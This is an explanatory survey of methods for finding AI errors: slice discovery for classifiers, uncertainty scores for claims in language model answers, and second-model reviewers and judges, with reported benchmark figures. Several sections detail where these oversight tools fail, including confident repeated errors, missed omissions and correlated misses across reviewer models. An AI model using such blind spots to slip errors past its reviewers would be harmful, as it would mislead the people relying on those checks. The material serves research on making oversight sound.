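Domino (Eyuboglu et al., 2022) is a well-known early method for images. It uses CLIP, a model that converts pictures and text into lists of numbers, with similar numbers for a picture and a matching caption. Domino clusters the images by these numbers, favoring clusters whose members the classifier gets wrong in similar ways. It then describes each cluster with the closest phrase from a stock of phrases. These descriptions can be baffling. *HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) quotes examples from an earlier evaluation, including "a photo of skiing at sandal".

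Yu and colleagues balance errors against similarity explicitly. Their program links each image to its nearest neighbors, then chooses a group of limited size that has both a high total loss and many links among its members. They tested it on a benchmark with known slices of three kinds, caused by misleading correlations, rare groups or noisy labels. Of the ten images the program placed most firmly in its slice, 47% belonged to the known slice for misleading correlations, 61% for rare groups and 61% for noisy labels, compared with 36%, 53% and 52% for Domino.

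### Describing first, grouping second

HiBug2 reverses Domino's order, so each slice has a readable description from the start. It uses a language model that can also interpret images to list characteristics that might matter, such as the object's color, the background and the sharpness of the picture. The model then tags every image, and the program calculates the classifier's accuracy for combinations of tags. To keep the number of combinations manageable, the program drops any with fewer than ten images and doesn't add more tags to them, since extra tags can't make a group larger.

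With a margin of 20 points and three tags per slice, HiBug2 found 1,086 slices for a classifier that distinguishes five kinds of bear. In one slice, the classifier had trouble telling apart polar bears and white teddy bears that weren't holding anything. Many of the slices must overlap, and some of the smallest are probably due to chance. If a classifier is right 78% of the time, its accuracy on about one in 20 random groups of ten images will be more than 20 points below that.

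The slices are still informative. Chen and colleagues gave the bear classifier 500 more training images from its worst slices, and its accuracy on new images rose from 78.0% to 83.9%. Adding 500 random images instead raised it to 81.7%. They also found that the worst 10% of slices overlapped by 86% on average across models that locate cars and pedestrians, which suggests that some scenes are simply hard. For the three bear classifiers, the overlap was only 31%.

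In *CB-SLICE*, Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) object that a separate language model can describe what the images in a slice share without identifying what misled the classifier. They use *concept bottleneck models*, classifiers that first predict recognizable concepts, such as "medium size" or "lake", and then predict the label from those concepts alone. Their method changes one predicted concept at a time to find which ones affect the label most, then clusters the wrong outputs by the classifier's scores for those concepts.

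In one slice, the classifier misclassified land birds as water birds because it had wrongly predicted that they were medium-sized. About 94% of the medium-sized birds in the data are water birds, so medium size was a strong clue. A description that mentioned only the water in the background would have left out the error about size.

Konforti and colleagues tested the method on four image collections with known slices, such as land birds photographed over water. In each cell below, the first number is the share of the ten most typical members that belong to the known slice, and the second is the share of all members:

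| Collection | Domino | HiBug2 | CB-SLICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land birds and water birds | 62%, 24% | 25%, 25% | 83%, 76% |
| Celebrity faces | 64%, 53% | 40%, 39% | 84%, 66% |
| Cats and dogs | 86%, 40% | 50%, 44% | 91%, 86% |
| Pairs of digits to add up | 41%, 2% | 50%, 56% | 100%, 95% |

Konforti and colleagues think their method probably does so well because it clusters only wrong outputs, so correct ones can't make the groups less distinct. The method requires concept labels for the training data and a classifier built in this way, so it can't be used with most existing systems.

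A clean cluster of errors may not help reviewers choose which new outputs to check. The classifier gets about 80% of land birds over water right, so even a reviewer who could pick out exactly those photographs would find an error in only about one in five. But the reviewer doesn't know which birds are land birds, and the classifier labels the ones it gets wrong "water bird", the same label it correctly gives to many water birds over water. A slice is most useful for directing attention if people can recognize its members without knowing the right answer, as they can with newsletters.

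### Slices in language models

In 2025, GPT-5 answered "Montreal" when asked whether London or Montreal is farther north. It also answered that someone moving from Ulaanbaatar to Paris should go south. Both answers are wrong, perhaps because the model associates cold places with the north. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to introduce a method in which a person helps define a slice, or group of related errors. The program shows the person an example, the person says whether it belongs with the errors already in the group, and the program uses the answer to choose the next example.

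This is active learning, but the labels record whether an example belongs to the slice, and the program requests labels for the examples whose membership it is least certain about. Zhang and colleagues tested it on online comments, representing each comment by the internal activations of the language model Llama 3.1. On several slices, the program was nearly as accurate with 2% to 10% of the membership labels as it would have been with all of them. In the best case, it used 250 of 12,504 labels and identified with 86% accuracy which comments had drawn a "disagree" reaction.

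The savings varied, and the best result came from a neural network that needed careful tuning. With a simpler classifier, a few hundred labels were enough for comments that mentioned women or Christians, which tend to share vocabulary, but fewer than 1,000 brought little improvement for "disagree" or "sad". The slices were also categories people had already defined in the data, so the experiment tests how quickly a program can learn the boundaries of a known group, which is easier than discovering a pattern of errors nobody has noticed.

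Slices can also help developers retest a system after a change. *CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) applies them to AI agents that fix software bugs. It groups test tasks on which the agent behaves similarly and either mostly succeeds or mostly fails. After changing the model or its prompt, developers run a few tasks from each group. *CASPER* then looks for signs of trouble in the agent's logs, such as jumping back and forth between stages of the work, and ranks the groups by how likely the agent's performance on them is to have gotten worse. Checking groups in this order found the affected ones earlier than checking them in random order. Because the groups reflect how the agent works as well as what the tasks are about, they may be harder to describe to a person than "white teddy bears".

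### Do people learn the right lesson?

A developer who looks at a slice has to guess what its members have in common and whether that causes the errors. Someone shown ten misclassified photographs of white dogs on grass might conclude that the grass caused the errors. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues tested slice discovery with people in *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023). Chen and colleagues cite the study as evidence that methods like Domino often fail to produce coherent slices and that their descriptions can confuse people who try to act on them.

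HiBug2 and CB-SLICE both respond to this kind of criticism. HiBug2 tags images before grouping them, and CB-SLICE ties its explanations to the concepts that the classifier uses. But their main experiments measure how well they recover known slices or how much retraining helps, which doesn't show that a person who reads the descriptions will predict the model's errors correctly. More accurate descriptions should make that easier, but readers can still generalize too far from an accurate description. For example, someone who reads "white teddy bears that aren't holding anything" might conclude that the classifier has trouble with all white bears.

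Developers can test such a belief on images that the program didn't use to find the slice. If they collect 50 new photographs of white bears and the classifier does as well on them as on photographs of other bears, the problem is narrower than they thought, or the slice arose by chance.

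## Which parts of a generated text are likely to be wrong?

A mail sorter gives each message one label, so one score per message is enough to decide what to check. A language model's answer can contain many claims, some right and some wrong. Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) collected answers to nearly 20,000 questions from the language model Qwen3-14B for *SPANUQ*. The average answer had 173 words and about 16 claims. If a program gives such an answer a single bad score, the reader still has to check every claim to find the wrong ones.

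There are also many correct ways to write an answer. A model writing about Marie Curie can correctly call her a physicist, a chemist or a scientist, so a low probability for "physicist" may mean only that the other words were likely too. By contrast, only one folder is right for a message, so a low probability for the chosen folder means that another is likely to be right.

Two correct programs can differ in almost every line, and a generated program can have one wrong line among 100 correct ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest scoring individual statements or blocks of code and using software tests to check correctness, but their experiments cover only factual text.

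Readers' doubts aren't always about a particular word. In the *U-Lens* study (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 12 people highlighted anything that seemed uncertain in long answers. They marked words, sentences and whole passages, but also relations between statements. One reader noticed that the same object was described as observed in 1054 and as "first detected" in 1968, although either date could be correct on its own.

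### A physicist and a date

Zhang and colleagues use the example "Marie Curie was a Polish physicist who won the Nobel Prize in 1901." The year is wrong, because she won the physics prize in 1903.

A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates a probability for every possible next token. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, convert these probabilities into a score for each word:

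uncertainty = 1 − exp(average log probability of the word's tokens)

Suppose the model gave the words in the example these probabilities:

| Word | Probabilities of its tokens | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Polish | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| physicist | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 1901 | 0.98 for "19", 0.35 for "01" | 0.41 |

The correct word "physicist" looks more suspicious than the wrong year, because "scientist" and "chemist" took up much of the remaining probability. Averaging also makes the year look less suspicious, because the safe "19" lowers the score for the whole word. The last two digits alone would score 0.65.

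Names, dates and technical terms often get low probabilities even when they are right. Zhang and colleagues give the example "born in 1879 in Ulm", which is true of Albert Einstein but an improbable sequence of words. The probabilities measure how predictable the wording is, and a specific fact is usually less predictable than a vague one.

Token probabilities can also be too high. Developers turn a *base model*, which continues text, into an assistant by *instruction tuning*, further training on examples of good responses. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of model on multiple-choice questions. Many of the tuned models put nearly all the probability on one option, so the score was almost the same for every question. Mistral's tuned models were an exception. Among models trained to reason at length before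 answering, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 kept their probabilities more spread out, but gpt-oss and Magistral did not.

### Asking the model how sure it is

Another approach is to ask the model for its confidence as a percentage. *SeSE* (2025) describes two ways to do this for a long answer. A program can split the answer into claims and then ask about each one, or have the model list and rate the claims in one step. In a variant called *P(True)*, the program asks the model whether a claim is true or false and uses the probability of the token "True" as the confidence.

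Models tend to state high confidence in their answers. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6-sol answered 123 questions whose supporting evidence was buried among other material. It stated at least 90% confidence in 118 of its answers, averaging 98%, but only 81% of those were right. Low confidence was a useful warning, since four of the other five answers were wrong. But about 22 of the 26 wrong answers had high stated confidence. Claude Fable 5's stated confidence was closer to its actual accuracy.

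Larger models and more reasoning seem to make stated probabilities more accurate. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) uses the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Lower is better, and always stating 50% scores 0.25 on the usual definition. GPT-5 scored 0.141 with low reasoning effort and 0.117 with the standard setting. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, but the much smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, worse than some older Google models.

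A model can have a good Brier score even if its stated confidence doesn't help a checker find the wrong answers. A model that is right 90% of the time and always states 90% confidence scores 0.09, but the checker has no reason to check one answer before another. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) found that stated confidence did not reliably separate right from wrong answers across model families.

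### Asking the same question again

A program can also ask the question several times, with some randomness in the choice of words, and see whether the answers agree. For a claim c in a long answer, *IUQ* (2026) calculates the share of the N new answers that imply the claim:

agreement = (number of new answers that imply c) / N

This avoids part of the problem with "physicist", because an answer can support a claim without using the same words.

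*Semantic entropy* applies the same idea to whole short answers. Farquhar and colleagues showed in 2024 that it could detect errors in a range of tasks. As *Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression* (2025) describes the procedure, a language model first groups the answers by meaning, so that "It's Paris" and "Paris, I think" go together. The program then adds up the probability p of each group and calculates

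semantic entropy = −Σ p log₂ p

Suppose a program asks ten times when Marie Curie won her first Nobel Prize, and each answer has a different wording. If every answer counts equally, the results are:

| Year in the ten answers | Entropy of the wordings, in bits | Semantic entropy, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1903 in all ten | 3.3 | 0 |
| 1903 in five, 1901 in three, 1911 in two | 3.3 | 1.5 |
| 1901 in all ten | 3.3 | 0 |

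Unless answers are grouped by meaning, ten ways of saying 1903 look as uncertain as three different years. Grouping fixes this, but it gives the same score to ten correct answers and ten answers with the same wrong year.

Agreement can still be a good guide to whether a final answer is right. Müller and colleagues tested four confidence measures on 685,000 long answers to science and mathematics questions, from up to 20 models. Only agreement on the final answer was well calibrated. Stated confidence was mostly uninformative, although somewhat better for the gpt-oss models on hard questions. But agreement on the final answer doesn't show which step of the reasoning went wrong.

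### Reading the activations

Asking ten or 20 times multiplies the cost of an answer. A *probe* is a small program that instead looks for signs of error in the model's *activations*, the numbers the model computes internally as it writes. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, used a simple formula:

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations for one token, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. The function σ converts the result into a probability that the token belongs to a made-up name, date, citation or similar detail.

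Obeso and colleagues got training labels by having Claude Sonnet 4 search the web for each such detail in the models' answers. In a phrase such as "born in 2002", only the last digits may be wrong, so the probe scores the whole phrase by its most suspicious token. This avoids the averaging that made "1901" look safer.

The table gives results for Llama-3.3-70B. The first number in each cell is the *AUROC*, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong detail gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen correct one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The second is recall when the method flags 10% of the correct details:

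| Signal | Long factual answers (LongFact) | Medical answers (HealthBench) | Short trivia answers (TriviaQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token improbability (perplexity) | 0.71, 30% | 0.64, 24% | 0.81, 50% |
| Spread of next-token probabilities (entropy) | 0.71, 30% | 0.65, 24% | 0.84, 55% |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71, 39% | 0.60, 26% | 0.81, 55% |
| Simple probe | 0.87, 65% | 0.87, 65% | 0.95, 86% |
| Probe with small changes to the model | 0.90, 72% | 0.91, 71% | 0.98, 95% |

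The probes did best throughout, and their advantage was largest on long answers. These figures all depend on imperfect labels. When Obeso and colleagues planted known errors in Wikipedia passages, their labeling procedure caught 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged details.

In a report with 100 names and dates, ten of them wrong, even the best probe would flag about seven of the errors and nine correct details. As with the mail sorter, precision would be lower if the model made fewer errors, for example because it declined more questions. On Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* page, two versions of Gemini 4 have the lowest hallucination rate on its AA-Omniscience knowledge test, at 4%. The test doesn't penalize refusals to answer.

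Obeso and colleagues' probe also has trouble detecting wrong relations between real things. If a biography gives an actor a role that a colleague played in the same film, the actor, the role and the film all exist, so there is no made-up detail to detect.

### Twenty answers to train one probe

SpanUQ, the system of Zhang and colleagues, finds claims in a text and scores each one. It uses repeated answers only during training:

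1. Qwen3-14B answers a question once, always choosing the likeliest token. This is the answer that SpanUQ learns to mark.
2. It answers the same question 20 more times with random variation.
3. Claude Opus 4.6 splits the main answer into claims and records where each one is in the text.
4. For each claim, Claude decides whether each of the 20 other answers supports it, contradicts it or doesn't mention it.

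The claim's training label is

u = contradicting answers / (supporting answers + contradicting answers)

Suppose three of the 20 answers give 1901 as the year of Curie's prize, 13 give a different year and four give no year. The label for "1901" is then 13/16, or 0.81, because the four answers without a year are not counted. "Polish physicist" might get a label near zero, since the other answers can support it even if they use different words.

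The probe then learns to predict these labels using only the activations from the main answer. It averages activations from layers 22, 24 and 26 of the model's 40 layers, because the signal is strongest there. Each of its 32 slots can find one claim and estimate where it starts and ends, whether it is a real claim and how uncertain it is. Claims may overlap. The probe refines its estimates in a second pass, and the final uncertainty is 70% of the second estimate plus 30% of the first.

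Once trained, SpanUQ adds less than 3% to the time the model takes to answer. But it works only if the developer can access the model's activations, and each model needs its own probe. Creating the training data for one model took about 40 hours of GPU time and $1,000 of calls to Claude.

Zhang and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.939 for SpanUQ. The test labels came from the same 20-answer procedure as the training labels, so the AUROC measures how well the probe predicts disagreement between answers. To measure factual errors, they had five people check 2,000 claims against outside sources, and the checkers judged 372 (18.6%) to be wrong.

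The next table shows what would happen if each method flagged the 400 most uncertain claims. The last two columns follow from the error rates that Zhang and colleagues report for the other 1,600:

| Signal | AUROC for predicting disagreement | Precision for factual errors | Recall for factual errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpanUQ | 0.94 | 51% | 55% |
| Token entropy | 0.60 | 32% | 35% |
| SelfCheckGPT (agreement among ten answers) | 0.81 | 29% | 31% |
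| Stated confidence | 0.59 | 27% | 29% |
| P(True) | 0.53 | 26% | 28% |
| Random choice | 0.50 | 19% | 20% |

About half of the claims SpanUQ flags are wrong, and it finds more than half of the errors by flagging a fifth of the claims. SelfCheckGPT is the second best of these methods at predicting disagreement, but it is worse than token entropy at finding factual errors. Its AUROC is high partly because it measures agreement, as the labels do.

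The comparison puts SelfCheckGPT, stated confidence and P(True) at a disadvantage because, under each of these methods, the study gave every claim in an answer the same score. None of them could therefore rank the wrong year as more likely to be an error than "Polish physicist" in the same sentence. P(True) was also limited because the model answered "True" 93.8% of the time.

### The same wrong year every time

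If all 20 answers wrongly say that Curie won in 1901, SpanUQ's training label assigns the year zero uncertainty, so the probe learns to treat a false claim as reliable. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their labels don't identify false claims that the model repeats in every sample, and that agreement-based uncertainty is lowest on these claims.

Human checks found that 372 of the 2,000 claims were wrong. Flagging every claim that was contradicted by at least half of the answers that took a position would pick out 291 claims, 226 of them wrong. The other 146 wrong claims, 39% of the errors, were supported by most of the answers that took a position. Zhang and colleagues call these "confident hallucinations", although not every one recurred in all 20 answers. On a stricter count, about 91 wrong claims, a quarter of the errors, were contradicted by fewer than a fifth of the answers.

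The opposite case is less harmful, because a reader who checks a correct claim loses some time but doesn't accept an error. The remaining 65 of the 291 claims were correct. Zhang and colleagues examined 45 of them, and the answers conflicted in 40.

Token probabilities don't necessarily help with a repeated error. Chauhan (2026), in *DECK*, divides wrong answers into four kinds, according to which signal could reveal them:

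| | Wrong answer changes each time | Same wrong answer each time |
|---|---|---|
| Low token probability | Either signal | Token probability |
| High token probability | Agreement | Neither |

For a wrong answer that is both probable and repeated, Chauhan recommends a judge model with independent training, which may not share the misconception.

Repeated, confident errors may make up a larger share of the errors that remain in stronger models. On trivia questions, the best signals of each type had AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.84 for Llama-3-8B but only 0.63 to 0.68 for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Chauhan thinks this is because the larger models' errors are more often of this kind. But on PopQA, a set of questions about people and things of varying fame, agreement worked better for the two larger models than for Llama.

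Instruction tuning also seems to make confident errors more common. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked five base models and their tuned versions 22,267 factual questions. They counted a wrong answer as confident if its average token probability, calculated as in the word formula, was at least 0.95. The tuned versions made 10 to 35 times as many confident errors as the base models. For Qwen3-8B, the number rose from 50 to 1,768. Chat formatting explains part of the increase, but in a separate test of three models without it, the tuned versions still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors.

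Huang and colleagues took the questions that had produced confident errors and repeated each one ten times. The tuned models gave the identical false answer in 68% of cases. They also report that semantic entropy's AUROC fell from 0.78 for base models to 0.51 for tuned ones, barely better than guessing. Obeso and colleagues found a much higher AUROC, 0.81, for a tuned Llama model on trivia. Huang and colleagues describe resampling only the questions with confident errors, so their test may have concentrated on the cases where agreement among repeated answers is least useful for detecting errors.

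Confident errors still made up only about 11% of the wrong answers from the tuned Mistral-7B. Similarly, *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that a tuned Llama model gave the same output in all ten runs for about 12% of its false answers on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test. Comparing repeated runs can therefore reveal many errors in such models, but a reader can't treat agreement between runs as evidence that the unflagged text is true.

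Zhang and colleagues hope that activations contain signs of error that the repeated answers don't show, but it is unclear how far activations can fill this gap. Huang and colleagues looked at which token Mistral-7B would have chosen at each layer and found that confident wrong answers developed in much the same way as confident right ones. Chauhan trained a probe on unanswerable questions. It did no better than chance with the last layer of Llama-3-8B but found a weak signal in a middle layer.

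A probe's training labels probably affect how well it finds false claims that the model repeats every time. A probe trained on agreement, like SpanUQ, learns that such claims are safe. Obeso and colleagues' probe, which is trained on claims checked against the web, at least has examples of them marked as wrong. Neither study reports how well its probe finds these claims.

Highlighting only parts of a text can also mislead readers. Zhang and colleagues warn that people may assume someone has checked the unmarked parts. Whether readers assume this is a separate question from whether the marks are accurate, and answering it requires experiments with people, such as Villavicencio and colleagues' study of 192 participants.

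### Nothing to highlight

If someone asks which Nobel Prizes Marie Curie won and the model mentions only her 1903 prize in physics, the answer is true but leaves out her 1911 prize in chemistry. Marking the words that are likely to be wrong can't reveal this omission, because the text contains no words about the missing prize. The unreported second job in a food-aid file poses the same problem.

All the signals described here score words or claims that the model has written. For example, SpanUQ's training procedure splits only the main answer into claims, so a fact that appears in all 20 other answers but not in the main one never gets a label.

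A program could reverse the comparison and list facts that most of the other answers include but the main one doesn't. If 18 of 20 mention the chemistry prize, the prize would be a sensible suggestion to show beside the text. But the list would also include details that the main answer had good reason to leave out, and it would miss anything that all the answers omit. A model that reviews the text also needs information about what should be there to detect an omission.

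Omissions in programs are similar. If a generated program never checks whether its input file is empty, each line may be correct and highly probable. A test with an empty file would reveal the error, but someone has to think of it.

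## Can a second AI model find the first one's errors?

A reviewing model receives another model's output, usually with the question it answers and sometimes with the source material, and lists suspected errors. Each item typically quotes a passage and explains what may be wrong with it, so a person can judge the explanation instead of rereading everything.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, an early reviewing model that OpenAI trained to find errors in ChatGPT's code. In one example, a user asked ChatGPT for a function that opens files only if they are inside a directory called "/safedir". The function it wrote checked whether the file's path began with those characters. CriticGPT quoted the faulty code and objected that someone could get around the check with a similarly named directory, such as "/safedir2".

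### Training a critic on planted bugs

To train CriticGPT, OpenAI needed code with known bugs. It paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers and describe each one as if they had caught it in a code review. OpenAI also asked them to make sure an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The contractors then rated several critiques of the altered code, and OpenAI trained CriticGPT to write critiques that would get high ratings.

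CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than contractors, although the contractors spent a median of 50 minutes on each review. It also reported more bugs that didn't exist. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but included more false ones, so a critic's developer has to trade recall against precision.

McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT answers that one person had rated "flawless", most of which weren't code. When the critic reported a problem, people reviewed the answer again with the critique, and in 24% of cases they said the problem substantially lowered its rating. Without critiques, a second person rated "flawless" answers that poorly only 6% of the time. The critic may have picked out worse answers, its arguments may have influenced the reviewers, or both.

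### What a planted error can measure

Many later tests also insert known errors into documents and count how many the reviewer reports. This gives researchers an answer key without requiring an expert to find every error.

For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, some by altering text and others by deleting it. The best system, GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort, caught 71 of them, and the worst, a commercial tool called Reviewer3, caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93. The seven errors they all missed were omissions, such as a deleted statement that the authors had reported all their measures and exclusions.

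In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAIReview, an AI reviewer that works through a paper one passage at a time. It keeps a running summary of definitions and claims so that it can detect when a symbol changes meaning several sections later. The test used errors inserted into 24 papers from eight fields, and an error counted as caught only if the reviewer's comment quoted the altered passage and explained the right error. With GPT-5.5, the system caught 71.6% of the errors, compared with 59.8% when the same model reviewed each paper in a single step. Six models together caught 83.3%. GPT-5.5 caught 85% of the errors in experimental design or analysis but only 47% of small changes to formulas and numbers.

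Neither study counts false alarms. A comment on an unaltered passage may describe a real flaw in the original paper or an imaginary one, and it takes an expert to tell which. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on Litvak's ten papers, so more than 400 of them are of unknown quality. When Nguyen and colleagues offered OpenAIReview to the public, users liked 407 comments and disliked 283. The most common reason for a dislike seemed to be that the flaw didn't exist, but users voted on only 2.5% of the comments.

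Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, measured the precision and recall of a checker for published AI papers. GPT-5 first lists objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas, and a second call to GPT-5 removes suspected false alarms. People confirmed 263 of the 316 mistakes it flagged in the published papers, a precision of 83.2%. To measure recall, Bianchi and colleagues planted 90 mistakes in copies of five papers, and the checker caught 60.0% of them. It may find a different share of the mistakes already in an ordinary paper.

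Recall on planted errors also depends on how hard the errors are to find. Models quickly reached the maximum score on Litvak's first set, so Litvak replaced it with subtler errors. Nguyen and colleagues had a language model write their errors, and they warn that it may favor mistakes that other language models notice. When they checked 40 of these errors by hand, 33 were valid, five were ambiguous and two weren't errors.

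The models in all three studies reviewed papers written by people, so the results don't show how well a model would find the errors of a machine-learned system. A model's errors could be harder for another model to catch if both have learned the same misconception.

### A physical examination by telephone

AI scribes listen to medical consultations and draft the clinical notes. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports that two of three commercial scribes described a physical examination in notes of telephone consultations. This is an error of *commission*, because the note contains something false. Leaving out a patient's allergy would be an error of *omission*.

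*From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) draws the same distinction for legal drafting. A lawyer can look up a suspicious citation and discover that the case doesn't exist. But if a draft omits a case that controls the outcome, Williams argues, the lawyer can find the omission only by redoing the work the tool was supposed to do.

Fox and colleagues tested whether a second model could find both kinds of error by comparing a note with the transcript of the consultation. All 98 of the public reference notes they audited differed materially from their transcripts, so they listed the facts in each transcript and corrected the notes to match. They then made 500 pairs, each with a corrected note and a copy containing one error. The copy lacked a fact in 298 pairs and contained an added or altered statement in the other 202.

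They tried eight versions of a simple judge, which differed in whether it checked accuracy alone or completeness as well, whether it answered yes or no or gave a score, and whether it did this once or eight times. The main measure was how often the judge rated the flawed copy below the correct note, with ties counting as half, so guessing would score 50%. The versions scored 79% to 94% on added or altered statements but only 50% to 63% on omissions.

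In practice, a judge has only one note and no correct copy to compare it with. The version that did best on the pairs flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission, hardly more than the 6.5% of complete notes it flagged.

A judge can check a statement by looking for the part of the transcript that supports or contradicts it, but when a fact is missing, the judge has no statement to start from. Fox and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark, AbsenceBench, which attributes the problem to *attention*, the mechanism by which a language model relates parts of a text to one another. A gap contains no text for the model to relate to the rest. Models did much better on that benchmark when the researchers put markers where they had deleted text, but a reviewer can't add markers without already knowing where the gaps are.

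*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that models also have difficulty noticing what is missing from answer keys. They detected planted wrong entries six to seven times as often as planted omissions. Suppose a key for "words that mean big" lists "huge", "large" and "tiny". A reviewer can check each word and reject "tiny", but to notice that "enormous" is missing, it has to think of the word first. This may be a weakness of models more than of reviewers in general, since physicians in a study cited by Fox and colleagues caught omissions about as often as other errors.

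### Five remedies that didn't work

Fox and colleagues tried five ways to make the judge notice omissions. The first number in each cell is the result before the change and the second is the result after it. The last two rows use other judges, and the last row also uses a smaller set of notes:

| Change to the judge | Notes with an omission flagged | Complete notes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Check completeness as well as accuracy | 2.4% → 8.3% | 2.1% → 6.5% |
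| Give a score instead of a yes or no | 42.3% → 8.3% | 32.1% → 6.5% |
| Judge eight times instead of once | 4.7% → 8.3% | 5.7% → 6.5% |
| Add an instruction to report omissions | 13.1% → 25.6% | 12.1% → 12.1% |
| Let a program rewrite the instructions | 13.0% → 8.4% | 6.4% → 6.4% |

The first two changes mostly affected how readily the judge flagged any note, and judging each note eight times barely helped. The added instruction helped, but the judge still flagged one in eight complete notes. The rewritten instructions improved results on the notes used to select them but not on new notes.

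These judges had to answer without reasoning first, so they could not work through instructions step by step. In an earlier search, the program had written instructions to list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. When Fox and colleagues gave the judge a large reasoning budget, the same instructions led it to flag 36.9% of notes with an omission and 6.2% of complete notes.

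Fox and colleagues also built this procedure as a series of separate model calls. One call lists the facts without seeing the note, another grades their importance, and others check whether each fact is in the note. The checks use specific questions, such as "Does the note mention the clindamycin allergy?", instead of "Is anything missing?" In Williams's terms, the reviewer redoes part of the scribe's work. This version flagged 24.6% of notes with an omission and 2.7% of complete ones.

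The way the program combines the answers greatly affects how many omissions it finds. One missing fact out of about 38 barely lowers the share of facts that are present. On a smaller set of notes, flagging those whose share fell below a threshold found 7.6% of the omissions, while flagging any note that lacked a critical fact found 20.6%, with the same number of false alarms.

Both methods still miss most omissions. They almost never catch a fact that is missing from its proper section but appears elsewhere in the note: one method flagged four of 57 such cases and the other flagged none. The version with separate steps is also worse than the simple judges at finding commissions, because an invented examination doesn't remove any of the listed facts, so it needs to be used alongside a judge that checks accuracy.

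The corrected reference notes only stand in for a scribe's output, so Fox and colleagues also tested the methods on 261 real notes from commercial scribes, 87 of which had a verified omission. With its original threshold, the single-call method flagged 85% of those 87 notes but also 44% of the others. After they reset the threshold, it flagged 32.2% of the notes with a verified omission and 5.2% of the others. The best simple judge flagged 29.9% and 9.8%, respectively.

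At those rates, if 200 of 1,000 notes had an omission, the single-call method would flag 64 of them and wrongly flag 42 other notes. The simple judge would flag 60 of them and wrongly flag 78 others. On real AI output, listing the facts first mainly reduced false alarms, and both methods would still miss about two-thirds of the notes with an omission.

### Adding more reviewers

If one reviewer misses an error, another may catch it. If two reviewers each miss 30% of errors and their misses are unrelated, both miss only 9%. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for two models that accept the same false claim, and it works equally well for two reviewers that miss the same error:

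share missed by both = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of errors that the first and second reviewers miss, and ρ is the correlation between their misses. Both reviewers miss 16.6% of errors when the correlation is 0.36, and 14.5% when it is 0.26.

Gorbett and colleagues found these average correlations for pairs of models from the same family and from different families, using one kind of probe to read the models' judgments from their activations. Both models accepted 9.8% of false claims in same-family pairs and 8.9% in mixed pairs. With another kind of probe, mixed pairs did slightly worse. A reviewer's accuracy can matter more than whether it comes from a different family. In the example, if one reviewer were replaced with a model from the same family that misses only 20% of errors, and the correlation stayed at 0.36, the share missed by both would fall to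 12.6%.

The two planted-error benchmarks show how far real reviewers are from independence. The third column multiplies together the shares that the individual reviewers missed:

| Benchmark | Missed by the best reviewer | Missed by all if misses were unrelated | Actually missed by all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Litvak, 11 systems | 29% | 0.02% | 7% |
| Nguyen and colleagues, six models | 28.4% | 0.7% | 16.7% |

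Pooling clearly helps, but far less than it would if the misses were unrelated. Shared misconceptions may not explain the whole gap, because some errors are hard for every reviewer and a few that Nguyen and colleagues planted weren't errors. But Litvak's seven omissions suggest a common blind spot, and adding more models with the same blind spot won't remove it.

Pooling reviewers' flags keeps an objection raised by only one reviewer so that a person can judge it, while a majority vote discards it. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

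On nearly all the questions that the majority got wrong, at least one model had the right answer. Flagging every disagreement would direct a person to those questions, but it would also flag questions that the majority got right.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how many independent votes a panel is worth. The nine judges came from seven model families and had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which gives

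effective votes = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would be expected. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more strongly correlated among more accurate models and among models from the same developer. If that continues, better reviewers will each miss fewer errors, but adding another reviewer will help less.

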